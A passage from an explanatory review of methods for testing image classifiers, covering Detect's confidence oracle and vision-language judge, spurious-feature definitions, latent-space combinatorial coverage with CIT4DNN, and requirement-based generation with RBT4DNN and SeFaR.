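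### How far the score has to fall

In the study of glasses detectors, the threshold was 40% of the original score:

τ = 0.4 · |F(x)|.

If the score falls from 5.0 to 2.8, Detect flags the channel because the drop of 2.2 exceeds the threshold of 2.0. The network still predicts "glasses", but its confidence falls from 99.3% to 94.3%, using the usual conversion from score to probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

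Chen and colleagues call this test the confidence oracle. The alternative is a misclassification oracle, which reacts only when the label changes. Here is how the two would treat some invented cases:

| Score before | Score after | Loss | Threshold | Confidence oracle | Misclassification oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 | Flags it | Passes it |
| 5.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | Passes it | Passes it |
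| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Flags it | Passes it |
| 1.0 | −0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | Flags it | Flags it |

Because the threshold is relative to the original score, a face the network was initially unsure about needs only a small drop in score to cross it. A drop of 0.5 is enough if the original score was 1.0, but far too small if it was 5.0.

With a single score, a changed label always means a loss of more than 100%, so the confidence oracle catches everything that the misclassification oracle does. With many classes, it may miss some label changes. If "beagle" falls from 10 to 9 while "basset hound" rises from 8 to 9.5, the label changes after a loss of only 10%. A more basic problem is that adding the same constant to every class's score leaves the usual probabilities unchanged, so 40% of one score has no fixed meaning. For a network with many classes, the gap between the top class's score and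 the next highest would be a better basis for a threshold.

Detect uses the confidence oracle for irrelevant features and the misclassification oracle for relevant ones. This is sensible because a drop in the score doesn't indicate a fault when the edit removes the glasses.

A drop in the network's score may not always be a fault when the glasses remain. People are also less sure whether a face has glasses in dim light, although the right answer is the same, so a network whose score drops may be responding properly to weaker evidence. The confidence oracle would still flag the lighting as spurious. The oracle works well for finding features to investigate, but a tester who wants to count errors should change the flagged channels further and check whether the label changes while the glasses are still plainly visible.

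### Speed and precision compared with Mimicry

Chen and colleagues compared Detect with Mimicry, which mixes the latent codes of two classes, on 50 seeds per task. For this they mostly used a simplified Detect that skips the relevance judgement and pushes every sensitive channel until the label changes. In each table cell, the first number is for simplified Detect and the second is for Mimicry.

| Task | Seconds per test | Size of image change | Distance from the boundary |
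|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 1.3 / 96.8 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 3.00 |
| Gender | 3.8 / 96.3 | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.57 / 1.87 |
| Cars | 3.2 / 51.0 | 0.09 / 0.25 | 0.64 / 0.26 |
| Dog breeds | 3.7 / 12.3 | 0.07 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.42 |

Lower is better in every column. The size of the change is the pixel distance, scaled so that turning a black picture white gives 1. Detect also preserved the structure of the pictures better. It got much closer to the boundary than Mimicry on the two face tasks, but Mimicry got closer on cars. The difference on dogs could be due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the car detector reacts only to coarse changes, which changing a single channel may not produce.

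The 1.3 seconds cannot include ranking the channels with SmoothGrad, which took 5.8 seconds in the earlier trial. Adding that time would still leave Detect more than ten times as fast as Mimicry on glasses, but would remove most of its speed advantage on dogs.

On gender, the full version of Detect, which changes only the channels that the judge marks as relevant, ended up 2.44 from the boundary. That is worse than Mimicry and far worse than the simplified version. Chen and colleagues think that gender involves changes all over the face, which a few relevant channels can't produce. But the simplified version also changes one channel at a time, so its advantage presumably comes from channels that the full version excluded because the judge did not mark them as changing the person's gender. If the judge was right about those channels, the tests that use them are failures of invariance.

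### How reliable the judge is

The judge receives one wide image containing the original face, the changed face and a mask that marks where they differ. It is prompted to consider only whether glasses have appeared or disappeared and to ignore things like lighting. Detect repeats this for several faces and gives the channel the majority verdict.

A majority vote does not match the definitions. A channel that removes the glasses from two faces out of five is relevant by definition, since one face would have been enough, but the vote classifies it as irrelevant. Voting protects against the judge's occasional mistakes, but it also discards real exceptions.

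To choose a judge, Chen and colleagues asked seven vision-language models and 69 people the same kinds of question. The people answered 1,069 questions in total. On relevance, the harder task, Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed best with people. On labelling, six of the seven models agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. The researchers picked the Qwen model, which is small and cheap to run.

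Later tests suggest caution about that choice. In *VDiff-Bench*, Wan, Zheng and Chang (2026) showed models pairs of similar pictures and four statements, one of which correctly described a difference. The same Qwen model picked the right statement 58.0% of the time overall, and 53.2% of the time when something had appeared or disappeared. Guessing among the three statements that describe a change would give 33.3%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 89.6% overall but only 75.1% on appearances and disappearances.

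These error rates don't carry over directly to Detect, because Wan and colleagues wrote their wrong options to be tempting and many of the differences were tiny, while Detect's judge knows what to look for and has a mask to help. It is more worrying that the Qwen model chose "no difference" for about a quarter of all the questions, although every pair did differ. If Detect's judge overlooks vanished glasses, a relevant channel is labeled spurious and the network's correct response is counted as a fault. A vote gives little protection if the judge makes the same mistake on every face.

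Joining the pictures into one image probably does little harm here. Kim, Lee and Park (2026), in *VLM-SubtleBench*, found that joining them lowered GPT-5's accuracy in nine of ten categories of change. The exception was whether an object is present, the category closest to the glasses question, where accuracy was 75.4% with separate pictures and 75.5% with joined ones. Adding a difference image to the two originals raised accuracy in this category to 78.0%.

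A model judge that agrees well with people on average may not preserve a comparison between two networks. In four of five experiments in *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the inner workings of image generators, a newer Qwen model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with one another. Yet one gap shrank from 7.9 percentage points with the annotators' labels to 2.5 with the model's, and was no longer statistically significant.

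### Two glasses detectors with different habits

Chen and colleagues used Detect to compare two classifiers. They trained every layer of the first, a ResNet50, on CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs. The second was SWAG ViT, a transformer whose pretrained main part was left unchanged while only a small final part was trained for the task. On ordinary test pictures, ResNet50 detected glasses with 99.70% accuracy and SWAG with 99.17%. Other researchers had reported that SWAG was robust to spurious features.

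Detect examined both with 88 random faces. Its summary measure is the share of influential channels that are relevant:

R = relevant influential channels / all influential channels.

| | ResNet50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures on which a channel was influential | 548 | 524 |
| Of these, pictures from channels that influenced more than one | 415 | 168 |
| Number of such recurring channels | 94 | 60 |
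| Relevant / spurious pictures | 329 / 86 | 55 / 113 |
| Relevant / spurious channels | 68 / 36 | 39 / 56 |
| R | 68/104 = 0.65 | 39/95 = 0.41 |

ResNet50 seems to respond mostly to glasses, and SWAG mostly to other things. ResNet50's spurious features included eyebrow height, clothing and the style of the frames, while SWAG's were more global, such as face width, lighting and exposure.

ResNet50 had 94 recurring channels, but its relevant and spurious channels add up to 104. SWAG had 60 recurring channels, but the same sum is 95. If both counts cover only recurring channels, at least 10 of ResNet50's and 35 of SWAG's must be counted as both relevant and spurious, which should be impossible if a vote assigns each channel to only one category. Perhaps each count includes every channel with at least one picture of that kind.

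In that case, the definitions would make all the mixed channels relevant, since one pair is enough. The shares would then be 68/94 = 0.72 for ResNet50 and 39/60 = 0.65 for SWAG, which would close most of the gap. Counting pictures instead of channels widens the gap, to 0.79 against 0.33. ResNet50 has the higher share each time, but its lead ranges from 7 to 47 percentage points.

The number of faces also limits the comparison. Each recurring channel influenced an average of 4.4 pictures for ResNet50 but only 2.8 for SWAG. If the judge voted on just those pictures, many verdicts on SWAG are based on two or three faces. A channel that removes glasses from 63% of faces would still fail to remove them from three faces in a row about 5% of the time. The table leaves out two-thirds of the pictures on which a channel influenced SWAG, because those channels did not recur.

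Rare dependences are easy to miss. A channel that affects 1% of faces has only about a 22% chance of turning up at least twice among 88 faces, even if the ranking always shortlists it. For a channel that affects 5% of faces, the chance is about 94%.

The 88 faces are enough to show that changing particular channels, such as the one for eyebrow height, can greatly change a highly accurate detector's score, provided that the channel does not also alter the glasses. They are not enough to measure the difference between the two networks precisely or to explain it. Chen and colleagues suggest that SWAG's frozen main part kept it from adapting to the task, but the networks also differ in design and earlier training, and the study tested only one of each.

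Chen and colleagues also tried SpRAy, an older method that makes heatmaps of the pixels a network relies on and sorts them into groups. The heatmaps repeatedly highlighted the area around the glasses, which doesn't show whether the network was using the glasses or something next to them. An eyebrow sits just above the frame, so a heatmap can hardly separate the two, but they can be separated by changing one and keeping the other the same.

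### Retraining on the tests

Detect's pictures can also serve as training data. Pictures with relevant changes get the judge's new labels, while those with spurious changes keep the seed's label. Chen and colleagues mixed one part of these pictures with four parts of ordinary CelebA photographs and retrained only the last layer of ResNet50. On a held-out fifth of the pictures that the judge had relabelled, accuracy rose from 0.935 to 1.000. Accuracy on the ordinary test photographs stayed at 0.997.

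Ordinary accuracy did not suffer, which is good news. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the held-back pictures came from the same generator and the same judge as the new training pictures. The researchers also split the pictures at random, so one version of a face could be in the training set and another in the held-back set.

At the start, the network's answers matched the judge's on 93.5% of these pictures, which lie close to the point where its answer changes. In most cases, then, the answer changed roughly where it should have.

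The judge relabels only relevant changes, so the test measures how well the network handles glasses being added or removed. It doesn't show whether the retrained network still reacts to eyebrows. Running Detect again on the retrained network and comparing its spurious channels with those found before retraining would check this directly.

### Who decides what is relevant

The person who writes the judge's prompt makes the main decision, which is what features count as relevant. The prompt for the glasses detectors defines the presence of glasses as relevant and everything else as irrelevant, so the model only has to detect which has changed.

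Researchers do not agree on what makes a feature spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four reasons for rejecting a correlation: it fails on new data (126 papers), it is irrelevant to the task (104), it is harmful (80), or a person would not use it (53). Some papers gave several reasons. Only 12 used the standard statistical meaning, that the relationship is not causal. Bell and Wang conclude that whether a feature is spurious depends on what the developer wants and can't be determined from the data. In one of their examples, an ImageNet photograph labelled "tench" shows an angler holding the fish. The angler is irrelevant because ImageNet has a class for tench and none for anglers.

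These reasons can conflict. Wrinkles do not put glasses on a face, so they would be irrelevant under Detect. But older people wear glasses more often, so wrinkles might well help predict glasses in new photographs, and a person looking at a blurry picture might use them too. A developer who wants the best guess from bad pictures could reasonably keep the correlation, but one selling a glasses detector to the public would probably not want it to work worse on young people.

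Other tools automate different parts of the decision. In 2019, *Testing Deep Learning Models for Image Analysis Using Object-Relevant Metamorphic Relations* assumed that the object is what matters, scored answers by how much they depended on it, and found that low scores were common across 20 image models. *SpurLens* (2025) has GPT-4 list things that often appear with a class, then filters the list with fixed questions, such as whether the thing can exist without the class. This avoids errors of perception because no picture is involved, but it cannot show what a latent channel does. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025), people write down what should matter for each class, and a vision-language model applies that to individual pictures. That seems the best division of labour, since people choose the goals and the model does the repetitive work.

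### Features that are relevant only sometimes

Lighting is irrelevant to identifying glasses until the picture gets so dark that nobody can see them. A strict reading of the definitions would therefore make lighting relevant, along with almost any other feature if the tester changes it enough. The definitions only work within a stated range, such as "brightness levels at which people can still see the frames". Detect's fixed step sets such a range in practice, although the step may be too large for some faces but not others.

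Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the seed. For example, coat colour may be irrelevant for a dog breed that comes in many colours but decisive for telling two similar breeds apart. Chen and colleagues skipped the relevance judgement for dog breeds because they doubted that a general-purpose model had the expertise, and they expect the same problem in medicine.

For cars, they took a different shortcut and treated every feature as irrelevant, because the generator produces only cars. That assumption may be too strong. The detector's accuracy on these pictures was 78.8% if only "car" counted as correct and 97.6% if "truck" did too, because some of the vehicles could pass for either. A channel that changes the shape of the body could turn a car into something people would call a truck, in which case the detector's answer should change.

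Even a clearly irrelevant feature may do little harm. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) points out that people also use context, and calls a spurious feature harmful only if it can trigger a class when the object is absent. For example, a classifier labelled pictures of bees on a bird feeder as "hummingbird". By that standard, a 40% fall in the score is a mild problem. A tester could apply this stricter standard with Detect by taking faces without glasses and checking whether changing an eyebrow channel alone can make the network predict "glasses".

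### Small side effects

If a channel clearly changes a relevant feature and slightly changes others, Detect treats the channel as relevant and ignores the smaller changes. This rule prevents some false reports of faults, but it can also hide a real fault. Suppose a channel removes the glasses and slightly alters the eyebrows. If the network reacts only to the eyebrows, its score still falls as the glasses disappear, and Detect counts the result as correct behaviour.

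The rule doesn't help when a channel mainly changes an irrelevant feature but slightly changes a relevant one. For example, the eyebrow channel that also fades the frames by a quarter lowers the detector's score by about 1 point. The glasses are still visible, so the judge should answer that they remain. On a face with a score of 2, the threshold is 0.8, so Detect flags the eyebrows as spurious even though they don't affect the detector's score. On a face with a score of 5, the threshold is 2, so Detect doesn't flag the same channel.

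Faces without glasses provide an easy check here too, because they have no frames to fade. If thicker eyebrows still push the score towards "glasses", the eyebrows, or something else that changes with them, are responsible. If the score hardly moves, the fading frames are the more likely cause.

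## Covering combinations of features

Changing one feature at a time can miss a fault that occurs only when two features appear together. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) cites a fatal crash in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. Suppose a tester starts with a dark trailer under a dark sky, changes only the trailer, and then changes only the sky. Neither change produces the dangerous combination. Using many seeds helps, since some will already have a bright sky, but which combinations get tested still depends on chance.

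### Covering arrays

Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten features with five values each already have 9,765,625 combinations. Combinatorial interaction testing covers a smaller target: every combination of values of any t features, where t is usually two or three. The tests form a covering array, a table with a row for each test and a column for each feature. This one has t = 2:

| Test | Glasses | Lighting | Hair |
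|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Front | Short |
| 2 | Yes | Side | Long |
| 3 | No | Front | Long |
| 4 | No | Side | Short |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values, so four tests cover every pair, while testing every full combination would take eight. But no test has glasses, side lighting and short hair, so the tests would miss a fault that needs all three. The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of t-way combinations that appear in it.

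*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find over 90% of software failures. This finding is the usual reason for keeping t small, but it may not carry over to neural networks, whose outputs can depend on many features at once.

### Counting combinations in a latent space

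A covering array requires a list of features, and nobody has one for photographs. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) used the latent coordinates of an autoencoder instead. Byun and Rayadurgam trained an autoencoder with eight latent coordinates on MNIST and divided each coordinate into three equally probable intervals, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. A test set covers a combination if the encoder maps at least one of the set's pictures to those intervals.

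On the digits of EMNIST, a larger collection with 28,000 pictures per digit, all ten digits together covered 83.6% of the combinations, and single digits covered 14% to 30%. Neuron coverage, an older measure of the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, was between 73.3% and 73.5% every time, so it hardly differed between a test set of only zeros and one with every digit.

Gaps in latent coverage are also easy to inspect. In an example from *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022), 45 digits cover 34 of the 100 cells of a two-coordinate space. Decoding a point from an empty cell shows the tester what kind of digit is missing.

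Dola and colleagues raised several objections to the 2020 version when they proposed input distribution coverage. With finer intervals and more coordinates, the number of full combinations can reach about 10⁸¹. Some coordinates carry no information, some combinations practically never occur, and the encoder will assign a code to any picture, even static. Their method deals with these problems in five steps:

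1. Filter out pictures unlike the training data. Their preferred filter trains the encoder further on a single picture and measures how much better the autoencoder then fits it. A large improvement means that the picture was unfamiliar.
2. Encode each remaining picture, using the mean for each coordinate.
3. Drop the unused coordinates.
4. Divide each of the others into intervals that are equally probable under the standard bell curve.
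5. Count the t-way combinations that the tests contain and divide by the number that are feasible.

The third step drops coordinates whose KL term is near zero. The sixth dSprites coordinate, which has no visible effect, had a KL term of 0.0014, while the values for the other five were about a thousand times larger. Dola and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.01 after looking for gaps between the values on three other datasets.

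Leaving an unused coordinate in would distort the result, because the encoder puts every picture near zero on it and the outer intervals stay empty no matter which pictures the tester adds. One Fashion-MNIST coordinate narrowly passed the cutoff even though nine of its 20 intervals were practically empty, which made 100% coverage unattainable.

The fifth step uses some geometry. If k coordinates each follow a standard bell curve, the average squared distance of a code from the centre is k. With many coordinates, nearly all codes lie in a shell at a distance of about √k. The tester chooses how much of the distribution to cover, such as 99.99%, and this sets the shell's inner and outer radii. A combination of intervals is feasible if at least one point in the shell has it, which a constraint solver checks. The order of the coordinates makes no difference, so with ten intervals and t = 3, the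 solver checks 220 cases instead of 1,000.

In a small example with four dSprites pictures, the filter removed one that was completely black. The autoencoder had five useful coordinates with four intervals each, which made 20 one-way combinations. The remaining three pictures covered 11 of them, or 55%. Adding two pictures decoded from the missing intervals raised coverage to 100%.

### What the percentage responds to

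Dola and colleagues used dSprites, whose features are known, to check whether coverage responds to new features or just to more pictures. They started with pictures that had only some of the sizes, positions, shapes or rotations, then added either pictures with a new value or many more pictures with the existing values. For example, a set with two of the six sizes had a three-way coverage of 60.6%. Adding about 12,000 pictures of a third size raised it to 70.9%, but adding about 221,000 more pictures of the first two sizes raised it only to 63.2%.

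The new values scored higher in 585 of 750 comparisons. They did not score higher for rotation, probably because a square looks the same after a quarter turn, so many of the "new" rotations did not produce new pictures. These results are good evidence that the measure responds to recognisable features, at least on a dataset where those features vary independently.

The evidence that coverage predicts faults is much weaker. Dola and colleagues built series of 20 test sets and found rank correlations of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of wrong answers. But each set contained all the pictures in the previous one, so neither number could fall, and a correlation close to 1 was almost guaranteed. To show that coverage predicts faults, they would have needed to compare sets of equal size with different coverage.

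Size also complicates the percentages themselves. The 10,000 MNIST test pictures had a three-way coverage of 59%, with 20 intervals per coordinate. This sounds poor, but any three coordinates have 20³ = 8,000 combinations, and 10,000 codes drawn at random from an ideal bell curve would cover only

1 − e^(−10,000/8,000) ≈ 71%.

When the researchers split the digits into those that tilt left and those that tilt right, coverage fell to 36% and 33%. They attributed the drop to sensitivity to tilt. That must explain some of it, but halving the number of pictures would by itself lower coverage from 71% to 46% for ideal codes.

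The same pictures also scored higher with autoencoders whose codes matched the bell curve more closely, so a tester can't compare percentages from two different autoencoders. The filter takes most of the computing time. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the preferred filter took about three hours, and a faster one cut the total to 15 minutes.

### From measuring to generating

CIT4DNN, a tool Dola and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs this process in reverse. It builds a covering array of latent intervals, picks a point for each row and decodes it into an image, so the tests reach 100% t-way coverage by construction. It needs no seeds, and because it doesn't use an encoder, the generator could also be a GAN, as Dola points out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (2023).

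For example, two coordinates can each be divided into four equally probable intervals, labelled A to D from lowest to highest, with boundaries at −0.67, 0 and 0.67. This gives 16 pairs of intervals, each with a probability of 1/16. The four tests (A, A), (B, B), (C, C) and (D, D) cover every interval of both coordinates.

Now suppose the tester wants only rare codes. A circle around the centre with radius r contains a share 1 − e^(−r²/2) of all codes, so 97% lie within 2.65 and 99% within 3.03. The ring between these circles contains 2%. The four middle cells, which pair B or C with B or C, extend only 0.95 from the centre and don't reach the ring, so 12 feasible pairs remain. Four tests can still cover each interval, for example (A, B), (B, D), (C, A) and (D, C). The array in the CIT4DNN paper has six rows because the algorithm adds rows greedily and does not guarantee the smallest array.

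A random point in the cell (B, D) will usually miss the ring. CIT4DNN then asks the solver for squared coordinates v₁ and v₂ that fit the intervals and satisfy

2.65² ≤ v₁ + v₂ ≤ 3.03².

The condition is linear in the squares, so it is quick to solve. One solution is v₁ = 0.04 and v₂ = 9. Taking square roots and restoring the signs gives the code (−0.2, 3.0), which the decoder turns into a picture.

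Every coordinate has the same intervals, so swapping columns of a covering array gives another valid array. For example, a swap turns the code (−0.2, 3.0) into (3.0, −0.2), which may decode into a very different picture. A tester can build one array for nine coordinates, shuffle its columns to get new tests, and reuse it with any generator that has nine useful coordinates.

### Nine coordinates

The MNIST generator in the CIT4DNN study had nine useful coordinates, each with 20 intervals. The number of full combinations is 20⁹ = 5.12 × 10¹¹. For three-way combinations, there are 84 ways to choose three of the nine coordinates and 8,000 combinations for each choice:

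84 × 20³ = 672,000.

Each test contains 84 of these combinations, one for every choice of three coordinates. It contains only one of the 8,000 combinations for any particular three coordinates, so at least 8,000 tests are necessary if all the combinations are feasible.

Every combination of three features is feasible when the shell contains the central 99% of codes, which lie between about 1.32 and 4.86 from the centre. Three coordinates at the inner edge of the outermost interval, 1.64 each, are only 2.85 from the centre, and the other six can take whatever values bring the point into the shell. Combinations can be infeasible only when more coordinates are fixed. For instance, if all nine are in their outermost intervals, the point is at least 4.93 from the centre, just outside the shell.

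CIT4DNN covered all 672,000 combinations with about 14,700 tests in 15 seconds. Random sampling from the same generator took about 100,000 tests and 137 seconds. Across five datasets, random sampling needed 3.3 to 7.2 times as many tests as CIT4DNN.

That comparison makes random sampling look worse than it is, because most of its extra tests go into finding the last few combinations. By the same formula as before, 14,700 random tests would cover about 84% of three-way combinations. The covering array matters most to a tester who needs the remaining 16% or wants to state that none are missing.

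### Faults in ordinary and rare pictures

CIT4DNN's tests have no labels, so Dola and colleagues ran two networks on each picture and counted a fault when the networks disagreed. Besides MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used SVHN (photographs of house numbers), TaxiNet (runway pictures from which a network estimates an aircraft's heading) and a simulated driving dataset from Udacity. For headings and steering angles, a fault meant that the two networks' outputs pointed in opposite directions and differed by more than 5% of the output range.

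According to the CIT4DNN paper's introduction, CIT4DNN achieved 9 times the coverage and found 6.5 times the faults of SINVAD, an evolutionary search through an autoencoder's latent space, in a ninetieth of the time. In the detailed results for ordinary pictures, its coverage was only 5 times as high, and it found more faults on two of the three datasets. On the third, MNIST, SINVAD found 842 faults and CIT4DNN found 671. However, SINVAD had run for five hours, while CIT4DNN took less than a minute to double its tests with a shuffled array, which raised its count to 1,339. SINVAD's low coverage is also unsurprising, since it was not designed for coverage.

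CIT4DNN's main advantage is in generating rare inputs. Only about one random code in 10,000 falls in the rarest region tested, between the 99.99% and 99.9999% shells. For MNIST, random sampling drew 1.5 billion codes in an hour but covered only 88% of the three-way combinations in this region, while CIT4DNN covered all of them with 16,100 tests in 74 seconds. SINVAD was also not designed to search such regions. In a less rare region, between the 99% and 99.99% shells, CIT4DNN achieved more than 50 times SINVAD's coverage and found more than 50 times as many faults, though in the paper's introduction both ratios are above 100.

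Rare codes caused more disagreement on four of the five datasets. The table shows the share of tests on which the two networks disagreed. The last column is the sum of the two networks' error rates on real test pictures, which is the most they could have disagreed on those pictures.

| Dataset | Central 99% of codes | Rarest region | Limit on real test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 19.6% | 2.4% |
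| Fashion-MNIST | 24.4% | 27.0% | 14.2% |
| SVHN | 18.6% | 24.6% | 8.3% |
| TaxiNet | 12.9% | 17.0% | – |
| Udacity | 6.0% | 6.0% | – |

Dola and colleagues suggest that faults are more common among rarer inputs. The MNIST figures fit this well, the Fashion-MNIST figures only slightly, and the Udacity figures not at all.

Even for the central codes, the networks disagreed far more than they could have on real pictures. Some of the extra disagreement may come from faults that the ordinary test set misses, but some probably comes from generated pictures without a clear label, on which neither network is really wrong. This doubt is stronger for the rare codes, because the researchers measured realism only for the central 99%. They expect pictures from codes far enough from the center to stop resembling the training data, and they leave finding that limit to future work.

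"Rare" also has a technical meaning here. CIT4DNN cuts equal shares from both ends of the distribution of distances. In two dimensions, cutting both ends instead of only the far end moves the outer ring from 2.65–3.03 to 2.90–3.26 and adds an inner ring at 0.10–0.17. Codes in the inner ring are rare only because the region is small. They are close to the average code, so they may well decode into ordinary pictures. A white trailer under a bright sky counts as a rare input only if the generator has learned to draw it and places it far from the centre.

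### What full coverage guarantees

CIT4DNN's 100% coverage refers to intervals of latent coordinates, which need not match values of features. Tests can cover every interval without varying a feature at all. For example, in the spot generator with rotated axes, the spot's position is (u₁ − u₂)/√2. The four tests (A, A), (B, B), (C, C) and (D, D) have full one-way coverage. But if each test uses the middle value of its interval for both coordinates, u₁ − u₂ is always zero, so the spot gets brighter from test to test without moving.

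Two-way coverage would fix this example, because it also includes pairs such as (A, D), in which the spot is far to one side. But t-way coverage is reliable only for features that together depend on at most t coordinates. If position depends on two coordinates and brightness on two others, covering their combinations requires t = 4. Dola and colleagues argued in 2023 that the intervals will include a feature however the autoencoder encodes it, because they span the whole latent space. This is true of the full set of interval combinations, but three-way coverage leaves out most of them.

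The best evidence on features that people recognise comes from a comparison with DeepHyperion-CS, a tool that varies features chosen by human assessors. For MNIST, these were brightness, orientation and "moves". Dola and colleagues laid out each pair of features as a grid and counted the cells that each tool's tests filled. CIT4DNN's ordinary and rare tests together filled more cells than DeepHyperion-CS, although they took under two minutes to generate, while DeepHyperion-CS ran for an hour.

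So CIT4DNN's tests vary in ways that people would recognise, at least on handwritten digits. The covering array's contribution is less clear, because the study did not test how much of the same grids an equal number of random pictures from the generator would fill. Random pictures might have done nearly as well. Raising t from 1 to 3 filled more cells but also increased the number of tests from at least 20 to more than 14,000.

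The generator also limits what coverage of the latent space can show. The researchers used a separate vision network to check how many real test pictures had a similar generated picture. The share was 90% for TaxiNet, 75% for MNIST and 27% for Udacity. A test set for the steering networks could therefore reach 100% three-way coverage even though most real road pictures resemble none of the tests.

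Full coverage also doesn't include the sunny castle if the generator never learned to draw one. Input distribution coverage could make this worse. If someone added a photograph of a sunny castle to the test set, the method's filter might remove it as unlike the training data, and the coverage report would not show that the most useful test was missing. A tester should look through the rejected pictures before discarding them.

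Recent work treats these measures with some caution. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes CIT4DNN as a way to increase the diversity of features and contrasts it with LV-CIT, which covers combinations of labels by assembling pictures from objects whose labels are known. Testers using LV-CIT can vary only what somebody has labelled, but they know what each combination means.

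*M³-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about pictures, shows how much the guarantee depends on the choice of factors. If every altered version of a picture counts as a value of one factor, and every altered version of the question as a value of another, then two-way coverage requires pairing every altered picture with every altered question. Splitting each alteration into type and strength allows fewer tests, but they no longer include every pairing. In a latent space, training the autoencoder determines the factors, and nobody reviews them.

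*M³-Test* also judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes on requests the model originally handled correctly, rather than by input coverage alone. One reason is earlier evidence that raising neuron coverage does not reliably find more defects. That evidence does not concern latent coverage, but the correlations from the nested test sets are too weak to show that latent coverage does better.

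Other recent generators are designed to find failures directly. Like Latte, the method in *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) takes its codes from a learned list. Such a list has no obvious equivalent to the equal intervals of a bell curve, so a tester who wanted coverage would have to define the combinations another way.

### Combinations and invariances

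The rows of a covering array differ in many features at once, and the correct answer may differ too, so the array alone does not test an invariance. A tester can use each row as a starting point, change one irrelevant feature, and compare the network's two outputs. This shows whether an invariance that holds for most pictures fails for unusual combinations of the other features.

Another approach is to fix the label. Byun and Rayadurgam generated digits with an autoencoder that receives the intended label along with the latent code. If a tester held the label at "7" and covered combinations of the latent code's coordinates, every answer other than "7" would be a possible failure of invariance. This would take one array per class, or about 147,000 tests for the ten digits at the array size used for MNIST.

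People would still have to check the failures. Byun and Rayadurgam sampled codes at random instead of using a covering array, and needed about 300,000 pictures to collect 1,000 that a digit classifier got wrong. They checked these by hand in 28 minutes and accepted 663 as real failures. The rest were too confusing for a person or did not show the intended digit.

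## Naming the feature in words instead of finding a latent direction

Even when tests cover a whole latent space, someone still has to work out which features the tests varied. With a text-guided image generator, the tester can instead start by naming the feature, for example by asking for "a green car". RBT4DNN and SeFaR, two related tools from the University of Virginia and its partners, build tests this way.

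### RBT4DNN: from a requirement to a set of pictures

*RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) takes requirements of the form "if precondition, then the network shall postcondition". One requirement, based on a Virginia law against following another car too closely, is that if a vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane, the network must not accelerate. This is deliberately weaker than the law, so a network that breaks the requirement also breaks the law.

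The tool then works as follows:

1. Split the precondition into simple terms, such as "within 10 metres" and "in the same lane", and label each training picture with the terms that apply. For driving pictures, a program reads the terms off a scene graph, which lists the objects in the scene and their relative positions. For faces, a vision-language model answers a yes-or-no question about each term.
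2. Keep only the training pictures that meet the precondition.
3. Fine-tune Flux, a diffusion model, on these pictures, with the precondition as their caption. This takes between 52 and 83 minutes on average, depending on the dataset, and each requirement gets its own fine-tuned model.
4. Generate new pictures with the precondition as the prompt.
5. Run the network under test on each picture and check the postcondition, here that the acceleration output is not above zero.

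The postcondition serves as the oracle, so nobody has to label the new pictures, but a failure counts only if the picture meets the precondition. Fine-tuning helps because the original Flux produced pictures that fit the text but not what the camera would see. For example, it drew cars driving towards the viewer and changed the viewing height.

Mozumder and colleagues wrote 23 requirements: six for MNIST digits, six for celebrity faces, seven for simulated driving and four for ImageNet. The face requirements come closest to feature invariances. One requires the network to detect glasses when a person has glasses and wavy hair.

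On the first three datasets, according to separate classifiers, 91.9% of the generated pictures met their precondition. The average was 95.2% for faces and 82.3% for driving. These figures are rough, because the same classifiers detected the precondition in only 85.2% of the real face photographs whose labels met it. Some of those labels were wrong, particularly for wavy hair.

### What the failures turned out to be

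The networks failed some tests for 17 of the 19 requirements on these three datasets. The estimated rate of false alarms, as a share of all tests rather than of failures, was always below 11.5%. For the requirement to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is within 10 metres, the rate was 11.3%, but all 30 failing pictures that the researchers inspected showed a vehicle too close for the requirement to apply. After they removed pictures with vehicles 16 to 25 metres ahead from the fine-tuning data, only one test in 1,000 failed, and that picture didn't meet the precondition either. So at most 16 requirements had real failures.

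Another requirement was to slow down for a red or yellow light. The network often failed to do this, but in the pictures where it failed, the light was far down the road. The researchers suggest limiting the requirement to lights within 25 metres, which seems right, since few drivers would brake for such a distant light.

On ImageNet, three classifiers passed between 93.7% and 99.5% of the tests, depending on the classifier and the requirement. They did worst on insects. When all three failed, their most common answers were "cardoon" and "daisy", because the generator had put the insect on a flower. One classifier also made the clearer mistake of labelling insects as ticks.

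None of these tests compares a picture with an altered copy, so if a network misses the glasses on a person with wavy hair, the hair may be unrelated to the error. When Mozumder and colleagues compared failing and passing faces, they suspected that gender contributed to the failures, although no precondition included it.

### SeFaR: editing pictures that the network gets right

SeFaR, which Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SeFaR*, published in August 2026, does make such comparisons. It starts with a picture x that meets the precondition and on which the network behaves correctly. It then edits a feature f to produce x′, and the requirement for the edited picture is

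pre(x′) ⇒ post(N(x′)),

where N is the network under test. The features must be irrelevant to the precondition, and a domain expert decides which ones are.

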